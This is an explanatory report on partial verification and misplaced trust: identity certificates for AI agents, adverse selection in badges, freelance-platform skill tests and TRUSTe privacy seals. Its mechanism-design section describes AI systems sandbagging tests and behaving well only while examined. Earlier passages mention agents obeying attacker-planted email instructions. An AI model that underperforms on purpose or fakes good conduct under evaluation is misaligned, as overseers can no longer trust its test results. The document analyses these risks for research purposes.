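# Partial verification and misplaced trust in AI agents and model claims

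## What a verification signal shows and what people infer from it

A verification signal is a visible mark, such as a badge, seal, signature or certificate, that indicates something has passed a check. Online marketplaces put such marks next to sellers, and browsers have put them next to web addresses. Developers have recently begun to build them for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks and make payments on someone's behalf. Almost every check covers only some of the properties that matter to the person relying on it, so the verification is partial. People still have to decide what to believe about the rest, and a mark that is accurate about one property can leave them badly wrong about another.

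A company's payment agent is instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier, and the supplier's invoicing agent presents its credentials. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for an internet protocol, uses this scenario to argue for tying every agent's identity to a web domain. A registrar confirms that the agent's operator controls the domain and issues a certificate. The payment agent can then check cryptographically that the invoicing agent belongs to that domain. Suppose the check succeeds, and the paying company concludes that the supplier's agent will handle the money safely.

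The registrar in the scheme establishes who the agent is but, as Courtney and colleagues state, does not evaluate whether it is well governed or well behaved. The invoicing agent might bill twice or obey instructions that an attacker had planted in an email, and its certificate would still be valid. The buyer may still be right to infer good behavior from the certificate, since the operators who bother to register may generally be the careful ones. Whether that inference is sound depends on facts about those operators that the certificate does not contain.

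### Terms

In this case, control of the domain is the verified attribute, meaning the property that the check covers. Safe handling of money is an unverified attribute, which the reader of the signal cares about but the check does not cover. The scope of a check is everything it covers: which attribute, which version, under what conditions and until when. Version and date are easy to forget. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. The certificate stays valid and the service stays up, but the service no longer runs the code that the auditors examined.

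Trust inflation is the probability people assign to an unverified attribute after seeing the signal, minus the share of signal holders who have that attribute. It is measured in percentage points and can be zero, or negative when people trust a signal less than they should.

A mark can carry information about a property that its issuer never checked. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses signaling games, a branch of game theory that studies how messages acquire meaning. On that account, any observable output can be a signal, and its meaning depends on which kinds of sender emit it and how receivers have learned to read it. For instance, a company's declaration of ethical principles signals ethical intent only if companies that issue such declarations behave better than those that don't. Similarly, an identity badge signals reliability only if its holders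 are more reliable than those without one.

### When the inference is sound

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI agents, 600 are reliable and 400 are not, so a buyer who picks one at random has a 60% chance of getting a reliable agent. If 480 of the reliable agents and 160 of the unreliable ones hold an identity badge, then 480 of the 640 badge holders, or 75%, are reliable. A buyer is therefore right to trust a badge holder more than the average agent, even though the badge certifies only identity.

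The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a property once a piece of evidence has come in:

P(reliable | badge) = P(badge | reliable) × P(reliable) ÷ P(badge)

With these numbers, the probability that an agent with the badge is reliable is 0.80 × 0.60 ÷ 0.64 = 0.75. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) applies Bayes' theorem to website seals and shows that a certification should raise a rational consumer's confidence only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy sites do. The example meets this condition because 80% of reliable agents hold the badge, compared with 40% of unreliable ones.

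It may not continue to hold. Unreliable operators notice that the badge brings in business, and they can get one because the check requires only proof of identity. Suppose 360 of the 400 now have one.

| | Reliable | Unreliable | Share reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first, with badge | 480 | 160 | 75% |
| At first, without badge | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Later, with badge | 480 | 360 | 57% |
| Later, without badge | 120 | 40 | 75% |

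No reliable agent has changed and the registrar has made no errors, but a buyer who still believes that 75% of badge holders are reliable now has a trust inflation of 18 points. Badge holders are now slightly less likely to be reliable than the average agent (60%), so the buyer would do better to choose an agent without a badge. This happens once more than 320 unreliable agents hold the badge. At exactly 320, 80% of reliable agents and 80% of unreliable agents hold it, so it carries no information about reliability.

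Errors of this size grow when agents delegate to other agents. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that a chain's reliability is the product of its agents' reliabilities, so three agents that are each right 85% of the time give a correct final result about 61% of the time. Suppose a buyer needs three badge holders in a row to be reliable, and their reliabilities are independent. If each had a 75% chance of being reliable, the buyer would expect all three to be reliable 42% of the time. At 57% each, this happens 19% of the time.

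The worsening pool of holders is a case of adverse selection, in which less trustworthy parties are keener to obtain a signal, so its holders end up worse than average. The idea comes from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars, the "market for lemons", where buyers who cannot see quality pay only an average price and the owners of good cars withdraw. Mittal applies the analysis to AI agents that advertise their own skills. Reliability costs money, but an unreliable agent can publish the same advertisement for nothing, so the agents that invested in quality earn no return on it. Mittal proposes making false claims expensive, so that keeping up an overclaim through tests and repeated dealings costs more than it gains and honest advertising pays. The argument is conceptual, without measurements from a live network, but it explains why an identity check alone is a weak guide to quality,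 because proving control of a domain costs a careless operator no more than a careful one.

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman argues that such a seal can survive if users are slow to learn to ignore it because they judge current holders by the quality of past ones. Sites may also keep paying for the seal if some naive users never learn, provided there are enough of them to cover the cost of certification.

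### Four routes to misplaced trust

A reader's belief about a signal can start out accurate and then go out of date because the population behind the signal changes, as happened with the slow learners. The best-documented recent example is job applications, which are unverified signals. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com and used a language model to score how closely each written proposal fitted the job post. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once AI could write the proposals, tailoring stopped predicting completion.

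Employers in that market seem to have noticed, since their willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) likewise found that within six months of an AI writing tool's arrival, employers gave less weight to cover letters and more to past work on the platform. So employers probably overtrusted applications only briefly. But employers who correctly ignore a signal that is no longer informative still know less than they used to. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without the signal, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

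A reader can also believe that a check covered something it did not. Edelman observed that users seem to take site certifications as general indicators of good business practice, without knowing the certifier's rules. With AI agents, what was checked can be so close to what the reader assumes was checked that even a careful reader is fooled. Many agents publish an agent card, a file that lists the agent's name, operator, skills and address for other agents to read, and the operator can sign it. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) notes that the signature establishes who published the card, but that a validly signed card may still contain deceptive descriptions. Readers can make the same mistake when an agent changes over time. Mittal uses the word "drift" for cases where an agent's real reliability changes, typically because the operator swapped the underlying model, while its advertisement stays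 the same. Telling readers exactly what the check covered should correct mistakes about scope, so if their trust then falls, they had misread the scope.

Information may help much less against the halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgments of particular traits. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, people fill in traits they know nothing about, assuming that nice people tend to have nice attributes. This can be ordinary inference, and it is sometimes correct. In the strong form, the impression changes people's judgments of things they can see clearly for themselves.

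In a test of the strong form, 118 students watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with an accent. He was warm and respectful of students in one, and cold and distrustful in the other. Students liked the warm version much better (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most who saw it also found his physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found the same appearance irritating. Their ratings of his accent and mannerisms differed in a similar way. Another 34 students watched with the sound off and rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically in both versions, which rules out the explanation that he simply looked friendlier in one. When asked, the students who had heard the interviews denied that liking had affected their ratings. Those who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, believing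 that his looks and accent had made them dislike him.

The experiment concerned a person's manner, and a badge may well make a weaker impression than seven minutes of rude behavior, but the same design could be used to test badges. Two groups could be given the same contract summary from an AI agent, with an identity badge beside it for only one group. If the badge group rated the text itself as more accurate, even with the contract available for comparison, that would show a halo effect of the strong kind.

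Finally, when some items carry warnings, people may assume that an item without one has passed, a pattern known in research on false news headlines as the implied truth effect. A missing warning does carry some information, but how much depends on how many items were examined. If a reviewer examines a representative 100 of the 1,000 agents without error and puts a warning on the 40 unreliable ones, 960 agents carry no warning. Of these, 600 are reliable, or 62.5%, which is barely better than the 60% the buyer started with. A buyer who assumes that the reviewer cleared all 960 will treat them all as reliable and be wrong about more than a third of them. The same assumption would be correct if the reviewer had examined all 1,000.

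### Measuring trust inflation

A company can cheaply test whether a seal works in its favour. Edelman notes that firms can show the seal to a random subset of visitors and compare their registrations or sales with everyone else's. Many studies of trust have the same structure. These experiments measure how much trust rises but cannot show whether the rise is excessive. In the example of the 1,000 agents, a buyer's confidence goes from 60% without the badge to 75% with it, both before and after the unreliable operators join in large numbers. The experiment would measure the same 15-point rise in both periods, even though that rise is exactly right in the first and confidence should have fallen by three points in the second.

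The two periods differ in the true quality of the badge holders, which someone has to measure independently of the badge. Edelman could do so because SiteAdvisor, a firm on whose advisory board Edelman sat, ran automated visits to websites, gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. These measurements did not match the certifiers' rules, under which a site could send its registrants hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for a TRUSTe seal. The mismatch is a strength here because trust inflation concerns the property that readers care about, whether or not the certifier checked it.

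Agreement among observers is no substitute for such a measurement. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, cites an experiment by Talamas and colleagues in which people judged photographs of university students. The raters gave attractive faces high ratings for expected academic performance. Only a comparison with the students' actual performance could show that it correlated with perceived conscientiousness but not with attractiveness.

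Researchers also need to know what people believed without the signal. If a buyer would have put any agent at 75%, the badge did not cause that inflated belief. Researchers must also measure beliefs in a form that they can compare with a frequency. Ratings on a seven-point trust scale can show that one group trusts more than another, but not how far either group's beliefs are from a frequency of 57%.

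Measuring this is harder for AI agents than counting junk mail. Mittal is most concerned about answers that are fluent, well formed and false, which trigger no error message and look to the caller like success. Mittal suggests sending agents tasks whose answers the caller already knows. Giving such tasks to agents with and without a badge would fill in the missing column of the table, at least for skills with checkable answers. Honesty and safe conduct under temptation are harder to test this way.

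### A narrower meaning in mechanism design

Economists use "partial verification" in a narrower sense in mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties with private information to a desired outcome. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) considered a party whose true characteristics limit what it can claim, so that some lies are possible and others are not. They asked when the revelation principle, which lets a designer consider only rules under which everyone reports truthfully, still holds. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) identifies their answer as the Nested Range Condition, which requires that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.

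Without that condition, a useful rule may depend on people lying. Suppose a novice can pass for a journeyman but not for an expert, while a journeyman can pass for an expert. An employer who wants to reward journeymen and experts but not novices should reward only those who claim to be experts. Journeymen will then get the reward by falsely claiming to be experts, which novices cannot do convincingly.

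*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) bases its account of AI agents on the case of a party that can hide an attribute but not fake it. Capabilities fit this case because a system cannot pass a test beyond its abilities. A more capable system can pass any test that a less capable one can, but it can also fail on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Alignment, meaning whether the system's aims match those of the people it works for, can be faked, because a badly aligned system can behave well for as long as the test lasts.

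A high score on a sound test of skill is strong evidence that an AI system has at least that much skill, but a low score is much weaker evidence of inability, because a capable model can do badly on purpose. A certificate stating that a model is too weak to help with a dangerous task relies on this weaker evidence. A certificate of good conduct has a similar weakness, because the model may behave well only while it is being examined.

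How much testing helps depends on whether more capable agents are better or worse aligned. In a deliberately simple model, Bergemann and colleagues let a designer set an AI agent's permissions after an evaluation. If the more capable agents are better aligned, the designer can do as well as if it knew each agent's type. If they are worse aligned, the evaluation doesn't help the designer set permissions, and the best policy is to give every agent the same ones. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the analysis to long-term relationships and distinguishes verification, which limits the claims an agent can substantiate, from monitoring, which produces evidence about what it does. Tian also distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do. The buyer with $50,000 to send can cap the size of a payment without knowing what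 the agent on the other side is like.

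## Skill tests, badges and identity checks on freelance platforms

Freelance platforms are websites where clients hire strangers for remote work such as translation, programming and graphic design. Clients and freelancers often live in different countries and deal with each other only online, so clients have to choose from profile pages. *Do Microcredentials Help New Workers Enter the Market?* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2024) describes a large platform that asked not to be named. The platform verifies freelancers' home countries but not the education they report. It keeps its own record of completed projects and clients' ratings. Freelancers can take skill tests, and those who pass get a certificate on their profile.

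Each kind of check leaves the client something to judge.

| Check | What it establishes | What the client still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who stood behind the account when the platform checked | Who does the work now, and whether that person is honest |
| Skill test | Someone using the account answered enough questions correctly | Care, punctuality and the ability to handle a whole project |
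| Past work | Earlier clients rated what they received through the account | Whether a different job will go equally well |

Kässi and Lehdonvirta describe more than 300 skill tests, all multiple-choice quizzes on narrow technical facts. A freelancer who fails can try again after 30 to 180 days, and the profile shows only the best passing grade. Freelancers can also hide a passing grade, and they are much more likely to display one that is above the median. So a client who sees no certificate cannot tell whether the freelancer failed the test, never took it or passed with a poor grade.

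### What a passed test earns

A microcredential is a certificate for one narrow skill, usually earned through a short online test. Kässi and Lehdonvirta collected nine years of data on 46,791 freelancers and compared how those who passed a test fared in the 14 days before and after it. Few people become noticeably better programmers in two weeks, so a rise in income over that period should come from clients' beliefs rather than better work.

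Projects that freelancers won after passing a test were worth 9.7% more, or about $30 on an average project of $311. Earnings over the two weeks rose by 8.9%, or about $8. The number of projects rose by 5.5%, but the base was so low that it took about 63 certificates to produce one extra project. In a second comparison, with similar freelancers who had not taken a test, project value rose by 8.1%.

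The data do not include unsuccessful bids, so they don't show whether people also apply for more work after passing a test. If they do, part of the gain would come from that extra effort, and Kässi and Lehdonvirta say their estimates would then be upper limits. They found no difference in the observable characteristics of projects won before and after a test, which counts against this explanation.

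A simple comparison of freelancers with many and few certificates would have pointed the other way. In the same data, each additional certificate went with projects worth about 1% less, because freelancers in a weak position took more tests. Kässi and Lehdonvirta conclude that people take tests mainly because clients are unsure about them, and less because they are abler than their competitors. They describe a client's offer as a weighted average:

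offer = λ × (client's own estimate) + (1 − λ) × (estimate based on certificates)

Here λ measures, from 0 to 1, how accurately the client can judge the freelancer directly. Suppose a client's own reading of a profile suggests the work is worth $300, while the certificates suggest $400. If λ is 0.2, as it might be for a newcomer with an empty profile, the client offers $380. If λ is 0.9, as for someone with a long record, the offer is $310. The results fit this pattern. The effect of a certificate on project value was up to 1.5 times as large for freelancers with one completed project as for the average test-taker. It shrank with experience but was still positive for someone with 45 projects.

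Clients seem to have interpreted the certificates fairly carefully. A certificate tended to help only with projects in the same field as the test, and the gains generally went to freelancers with top grades. If passing a programming test had created a halo effect, it should also have helped with design work. Certificates also did little to help newcomers win a first project. Kässi and Lehdonvirta suggest that this is because tests don't assess communication, punctuality and trustworthiness, whereas references from earlier clients do. If this conjecture is right, clients paid more for the tested skill without treating it as proof of those other qualities.

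Other credentials may add nothing once a client has better evidence. Deschamps, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Perceptions of the Labor Market*, asked recruiters on one of Europe's largest freelance platforms to each rate 25 invented profiles with randomly varied traits. The recruiters had a reason to answer honestly because the platform used their answers to recommend real freelancers to them. They valued experience and a good reputation on the platform and disliked high prices, but a university degree or a prestigious former employer made no difference.

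Freelancers on the same platform expected prestigious credentials to count for much more than they did. Other recruiters made the same mistake when asked to predict their competitors' ratings. Freelancers who overestimated the value of their own characteristics also asked for higher pay and won less work, though this is a correlation. People can therefore misjudge a credential's effect on others as well as what it proves.

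### When the tests became free

One of the largest freelance platforms charged for skill tests until it abolished the fee without warning, letting freelancers take a test as often as they liked for free. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, by Bai, Gao and colleagues, uses the change as a natural experiment, comparing bids, prices and ratings before and after. The share of jobs that drew a bid from a certified freelancer rose from 11% to 48%, while the pass rate fell sharply. The numbers of new freelancers and new jobs held steady, so growth in the market does not explain the rise in certificates.

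Bai and colleagues use a small model to explain what abolishing the certificate fee should do. In the model, freelancer quality runs from 0 to 1, weak freelancers are more common than strong ones, and strong ones need less effort to prepare for certification. Everyone above some quality cutoff finds a certificate worth having, and abolishing the fee lowers that cutoff. The figures below apply their formulas to a cutoff that falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

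| | Share certified | Average quality, certified | Average quality, uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fee (cutoff 0.6) | 16% | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Without a fee (cutoff 0.3) | 49% | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The averages of the certified and uncertified groups both fall, even though nobody's work has changed, because freelancers between 0.3 and 0.6 have gone from being the best of the uncertified group to the weakest of the certified one. A well-informed client should therefore think less of both groups and see a smaller difference between them.

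On the real platform, clients rated finished jobs from 0 to 10. In the six months before the tests became free, certified freelancers averaged 6.09 and uncertified ones 5.77. In the six months after, the averages were 5.95 and 5.79, halving the gap. After Bai and colleagues adjusted for differences between jobs, clients and freelancers, freelancers certified through the free tests got ratings no better than those of uncertified freelancers, and clients were no more likely to rehire them. Freelancers who had paid for their tests still did better, though both groups held the same certificate.

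This adverse selection was milder than with the badge that careless operators rushed to obtain, since the new holders were no worse than people without a certificate. It still removed most of the advantage in hiring. Among freelancers bidding for the same job, those with a certificate had about 32% higher odds of winning in the month before the change, about 9% higher in the month after, and about 8% higher in the third month. The last two figures are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Bai and colleagues found no such drop when they repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in earlier months.

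Newcomers lost most when the certificate fee was abolished. The estimates imply that before the change, a freelancer with a certificate but no ratings had nearly four times the odds of winning a job as one with neither, and afterwards about 1.4 times the odds. Experienced freelancers could still point to past work, but capable beginners had lost their one inexpensive way to stand out. Abolishing the fee made certificates easier to get for people with little money, but also much less useful for winning work.

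### How fast clients corrected themselves

Clients differed widely, so the average fall in the first month doesn't show that all of them corrected quickly. The next table shows how much more clients paid for a certified freelancer, other things equal, in the six months before and after the change.

| Client | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least four completed jobs | $9 | $1 |
| Newly registered, no completed jobs | $25 | $11 |

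Experienced clients stopped paying a measurable premium for the certificate, as the remaining $1 was within the margin of error. New clients cut their premium by more than half but still paid $11 extra. Some of that may have been justified, because the certified group included people who had passed the paid tests. But experienced clients in the same market paid almost nothing extra, which suggests that new clients were overpaying. Because new clients keep arriving, like the naive users in Edelman's account of web seals, some trust inflation can persist even if every client learns.

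Being told about the change seems to have made some clients rely less on certification. The platform announced the change to freelancers but not to clients, and some clients had also worked as freelancers on the site. Over the next three months, these clients' odds of hiring a certified freelancer were about 25% lower than other clients', and the premium they paid was a little over half as large. People who work on both sides of a market probably understand it better anyway, so the announcement may not explain the whole difference.

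Bai and colleagues tested the effect of a certification test's price by asking 146 adults in the United States to rank six applicants for a web design job. Half learned that each attempt at the test cost $50, and half that it was free. Those who thought it was free gave certified applicants a somewhat smaller advantage, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and they still strongly preferred certified applicants. To judge a certificate, a client needs to know how many weak candidates have passed the test, which they can't learn just from knowing that it is free.

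Clients also overcorrected by no longer responding to the test scores that came with certificates. Before the change, a higher score improved a freelancer's chance of winning a job. Scores still predicted both ratings and repeat hiring afterwards, so clients who clicked through to them would have found a better guide than the certificate, which had become a poor one. Clients who posted jobs in both periods also became about 2.7 percentage points less likely to hire anyone.

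Showing test scores beside bids may be an easy remedy for this part of the problem. In a second experiment, 192 people chose among six applicants, with the test score either printed beside the bid or hidden behind a click. When one of the six was certified, the hiring rate was 81% with the score visible and 57% with it hidden. When three were certified, the rates were 75% and 54%. A visible score gives clients a reason to distinguish between people who hold the same certificate, though it does not restore the value of the pass itself.

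### Trust that spreads beyond the badge

A skill certificate belongs to the person who passed the test, but some badges also change what clients think of people who have no badge. *The Value of Platform Endorsement* (Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht, 2024) analyses an experiment that a major freelance platform ran for 27 days in 2019 with 598,772 users. An algorithm selected high-quality services for an endorsement badge, using factors including price, average rating and number of completed orders, and 1.2% of services qualified. A random half of users saw the badges, while the other half saw search results ranked the same way but without badges.

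Among users who came across a qualifying service, the badge raised orders for endorsed services by 40.6% and orders for unendorsed services by 2.2%. Because there are many more unendorsed services, they accounted for two-thirds of the additional orders. The evidence for the increase in unendorsed orders is weaker, however. The increase was not statistically significant across all users, and it appeared only when Bairathi and colleagues excluded those who had never come across a qualifying service. The remaining groups differed slightly in how much they had browsed before the experiment, so the researchers used weighting to correct for the difference.

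The gain was also uneven. Unendorsed services lost clicks and orders when they appeared in the same row of search results as an endorsed one, or in an adjacent row. Unendorsed services priced within $5 of the endorsed one had no measurable gain. A freelancer who competes directly with an endorsed service could therefore lose business even though the average unendorsed seller gains.

The rise elsewhere might have come from greater attention, the novelty of the badge or a better opinion of the whole platform. To separate these explanations, Bairathi and colleagues studied users who had seen a badge in one category and on a later day browsed another category without seeing one. These users viewed more services, clicked more and ordered more than comparable users who had never seen a badge. For example, someone who had seen a logo designer with a badge was more likely to hire a translator without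 one. The researchers take this as evidence that the badge improved users' view of quality across the site.

That view could be reasonable. A badge suggests that the platform checks what it sells, and a platform that does so may also keep bad translators out. But the translators were equally good whether or not users had seen a badge, so one group misjudged them. Orders alone don't show whether users who saw no badge thought too little of the translators or users who saw one thought too much of them.

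Zloteanu, Harvey and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Identity*, found a different way that trust can exceed the evidence, though they studied home rental rather than freelance work. They built an imitation rental site and asked people whether they would rent a private room in a host's home. In the first of three experiments, 124 people judged ten hosts each. One group saw only a photo of the host, a photo of the room and a short description. Another also saw seven more items, including identity verification, reviews, a star rating and the host's social media presence. A third group could uncover any three of the seven.

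Across the experiments, the extra items made hosts seem more trustworthy and sociable, and made the information about the room more credible. People also chose to rent more often. Any three items were enough to produce these effects.

The last result suggests that people don't read profiles carefully. Reviews by former guests describe what a stay is like, while an identity check shows only who the host is. If both have the same effect on trust, people are responding more to how full a profile looks than to what each item covers. The researchers had expected a result like this, because people usually decide from two or three cues. But they had invented the hosts, so the ratings can't be compared with how trustworthy the hosts actually were.

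One of the seven items was the host's reputation on other online marketplaces. Several start-ups have tried to make ratings portable in this way, so that freelancers could change platforms without having to rebuild their reputation. An imported rating can mislead because clients on the old platform may have given five stars for any job that didn't go badly wrong, while clients on the new one reserve them for excellent work. The type of work may also differ. If a taxi driver applies for work as a translator, a high rating for driving is fair evidence of punctuality and courtesy, but not of skill in French.

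A translator's rating from another translation site covers the relevant kind of work, but its scale is unfamiliar to the client. A platform can address this by showing how the rating compares with others on the site it came from. When the rating was earned for an unfamiliar kind of work, the platform can state what the job was and let the client decide how much carries over. An experiment that changes the platform and the type of work together cannot show which change leads clients to discount the rating.

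### Who volunteers for a check

Tests and checks are often optional, so a badge also carries information about the kind of person who wants one. Shi and Viswanathan (2023), in *Optional Verification and Signaling in Online Matching Markets*, studied a dating platform that let users choose whether to be verified. *When “Signals” Boomerang*, a study of freelance work, summarises their findings. Women of middling attractiveness were more likely to opt in than the most attractive women, and high-income men were more likely to opt in than low-income men. Verified users of both sexes received more contacts from people who ranked higher on these measures.

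Unverified men were more likely to have low incomes, but an unverified woman might be among the most sought-after users on the site. Economists call the second pattern countersignaling, in which people whose strengths are already obvious leave out a signal that others need. Anyone who treats every missing badge as a bad sign will misjudge these people. The same could happen on a freelance platform, where a well-known developer with hundreds of good ratings has little reason to take a multiple-choice test.

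*When “Signals” Boomerang* examines a platform where freelancers could attach a deposit to a bid as a guarantee. About 4% of bids carried one, and freelancers with middling reputations were the most likely to offer it. Clients were less likely to hire freelancers who offered the guarantee, and those freelancers did perform worse than those who did not, so a client who took the deposit as a promise of good work would have been too trusting.

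Clients do less well when they judge freelancers by their profile pictures, which no one has verified as evidence of anything. According to the same review, Troncoso and Luo found in 2023 that freelancers who look the part for a job are more likely to get it, although looking the part has no strong correlation with how well they do the job. Verifying the photo would not correct this error, because clients would still be choosing a programmer by appearance even if the platform confirmed that the face belonged to the account holder.

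### Rented accounts

The clearest gap between a checked identity and the work a client receives occurs when someone else uses the account. Suppose a freelancer passes the identity check and two skill tests, collects good ratings and then lets another person use the account for a share of the income. Everything on the profile is still true of the account holder, but the platform has checked nothing about the person the client is now dealing with.

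A client who unknowingly hires someone using a rented account is wrong about who is doing the work, but the work may still be good, since the renter might be a skilled programmer who could not open an account. If the renter is less able than the account's owner, the client is also wrong about the quality to expect. In either case, the client has sent files and passwords to a stranger, and if something goes wrong, the person on record is the account's owner, who never saw them.

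On a rented account, each job the renter does adds a rating, so the average gradually comes to reflect the renter's work, at least until the owner lets the account to someone new. The identity check and test certificates look the most official, but they stay wrong the longest because each records a single event and isn't updated by later work.

Repeating the identity check at unpredictable times would make it harder to rent out an account. It would confirm that the account holder had logged in, but not that they had done the work, because they could pass the job to someone else and upload the result. A client concerned about quality can learn more from a short paid trial or a live conversation about the details of the job. A client concerned about who sees confidential material needs to control access to the material itself, because a good result doesn't show who handled it.

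*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job posts on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where people and AI agents hire humans and where workers' profiles carry identity-verification badges. Four posts sought someone to act as an identity proxy, at a median of $60 an hour, and eight involved fraud with credentials or accounts. These posts show that some clients offer to pay for the use of another person's identity, which a worker who has passed an identity check could sell. The numbers are small and come from one unusual site, so they do not show how many freelancers elsewhere rent out their accounts.

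### Which studies measure trust inflation

Most research on freelance platforms records how people respond to a signal but not how good its holders are, so it cannot measure trust inflation.

| Study | Response to the signal | Evidence on whether the response was right |
|---|---|---|
| Kässi and Lehdonvirta | Project value, number of projects, earnings | None from these outcomes |
| Bairathi and colleagues | Clicks and orders | None from these outcomes |
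| Deschamps and colleagues | Interest in hiring invented freelancers | None possible |
| Zloteanu and colleagues | Ratings of trust, decisions to rent | None possible, since the hosts were invented |
| Shi and Viswanathan | Contacts from other users | Not tested |
| *When “Signals” Boomerang* | Hiring | Performance on the job |
| Bai and colleagues | Hiring and prices | Clients' ratings and repeat hiring |

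The studies that did not measure quality show only that a signal changes demand. In the two studies that did, clients generally responded in the right direction, both when they avoided freelancers with guarantees and when they discounted the free certificates. Neither study gives trust inflation in percentage points, because neither measured how likely clients thought a freelancer was to do good work.

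Client ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. A client who has seen a certificate may give a higher rating because of it, as the halo effect would predict, or a lower one because they expected more. Repeat hiring is a useful check because clients spend their own money on it, and it showed the same pattern as the ratings. But both measures cover only freelancers who were hired.

Bai and colleagues still come closest to measuring the error. The new certificates went to people who were no better than those without one, so any extra payment for a new certificate bought no extra quality. First-time clients paid about $11 more for certified freelancers as a group. Some of that group had passed the paid tests and did better work, so the $11 includes both a justified premium and a mistaken one. Separating the two would require prices for each kind of certificate holder, split by the client's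 experience.

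## Privacy seals and quality certificates in online markets

Edelman used SiteAdvisor's ratings to determine whether websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified American websites, deserved the trust the seal earned them. Most studies of freelance platforms could not determine this for badge holders.

Sites placed the TRUSTe seal on registration forms and checkout pages, where visitors decide whether to give an email address or a card number. Reputable companies had founded TRUSTe because they preferred private certification to new rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC endorsed private certification in 1999, and Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal.

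### What the TRUSTe seal covered

At first a site needed only a privacy policy to qualify for TRUSTe's seal, whatever the policy said. Later, sites also had to disclose what information they collected and how they used it, certify their own practices, and accept complaints through TRUSTe. Other requirements repeated duties that sites already had under federal law, such as offering a way to unsubscribe from marketing email, or under card network rules, such as encrypting card numbers. TRUSTe did not limit how much email a site could send or what software it could offer for download.

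A site could meet TRUSTe's rules while doing things most visitors would object to. One site on TRUSTe's member list, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a long series of partner offers. Its privacy policy allowed it to share their email addresses, and a test address given to the site received 485 emails a week. Anyone who read the policy could have expected this, but the seal gave visitors a reason not to read it.

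The sites TRUSTe certified paid it up to $7,999 a year, much as AI developers may pay their own auditors. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it granted a seal. Edelman cites a count of only two certificates revoked in its first ten years. Users had submitted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe decided that none required a site to change anything. Many complaints may have been unfounded, but it is hard to believe that all of them were. In its terms and conditions, TRUSTe told users not to rely on its certifications.

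### How the certified sites behaved

Edelman compared TRUSTe's member list with SiteAdvisor's safety ratings for about half a million of the websites most visited by users of a large US internet provider. SiteAdvisor counted junk mail, installed sites' programs on virtual computers to scan for spyware, and looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman made the same comparison for BBBOnline, a rival privacy seal run by the Better Business Bureau.

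| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The TRUSTe seal fails the test from the Bayes example because about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites held it, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these rates should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

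The trust inflation was small in percentage points. A visitor who ignored the seal and expected 97.5% of sites to be safe would have been 2.9 points too confident about a TRUSTe site, and a visitor who felt certain the site was safe would have been 5.4 points too confident. But the risk adds up across many sites. Someone who registered with 20 randomly chosen TRUSTe sites would have had a 67% chance of encountering at least one untrustworthy site, compared with 40% for 20 sites without the seal.

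TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated commercial sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways than a page of plain text. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites that had sign-up forms or offered downloads, with controls for popularity and type of site. Certified sites were still less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The estimated effect was still significant at the 5% level, but it was a third to a half smaller than among all sites, and the evidence for it was weaker. Complexity seems to explain only part of the original difference.

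Old member lists suggest that the pool of holders got worse over time. None of the 28 sites on the January 1998 list had a bad rating, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below 5.4% because the full list includes less popular members, which rarely had bad ratings. One would expect this pattern if careful companies built the seal's reputation and less careful ones then took advantage of it. But the evidence is indirect, because Edelman had only current ratings and assumed that sites had always behaved as they did at the time of the test. Dishonest early members that had since closed may also be missing from the ratings, which would make the first years look better than they were.

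### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study in a blog post. The company wrote that 12% of applicants, on average, fail to earn certification, and that every site that succeeds must first change its policies, practices or website.

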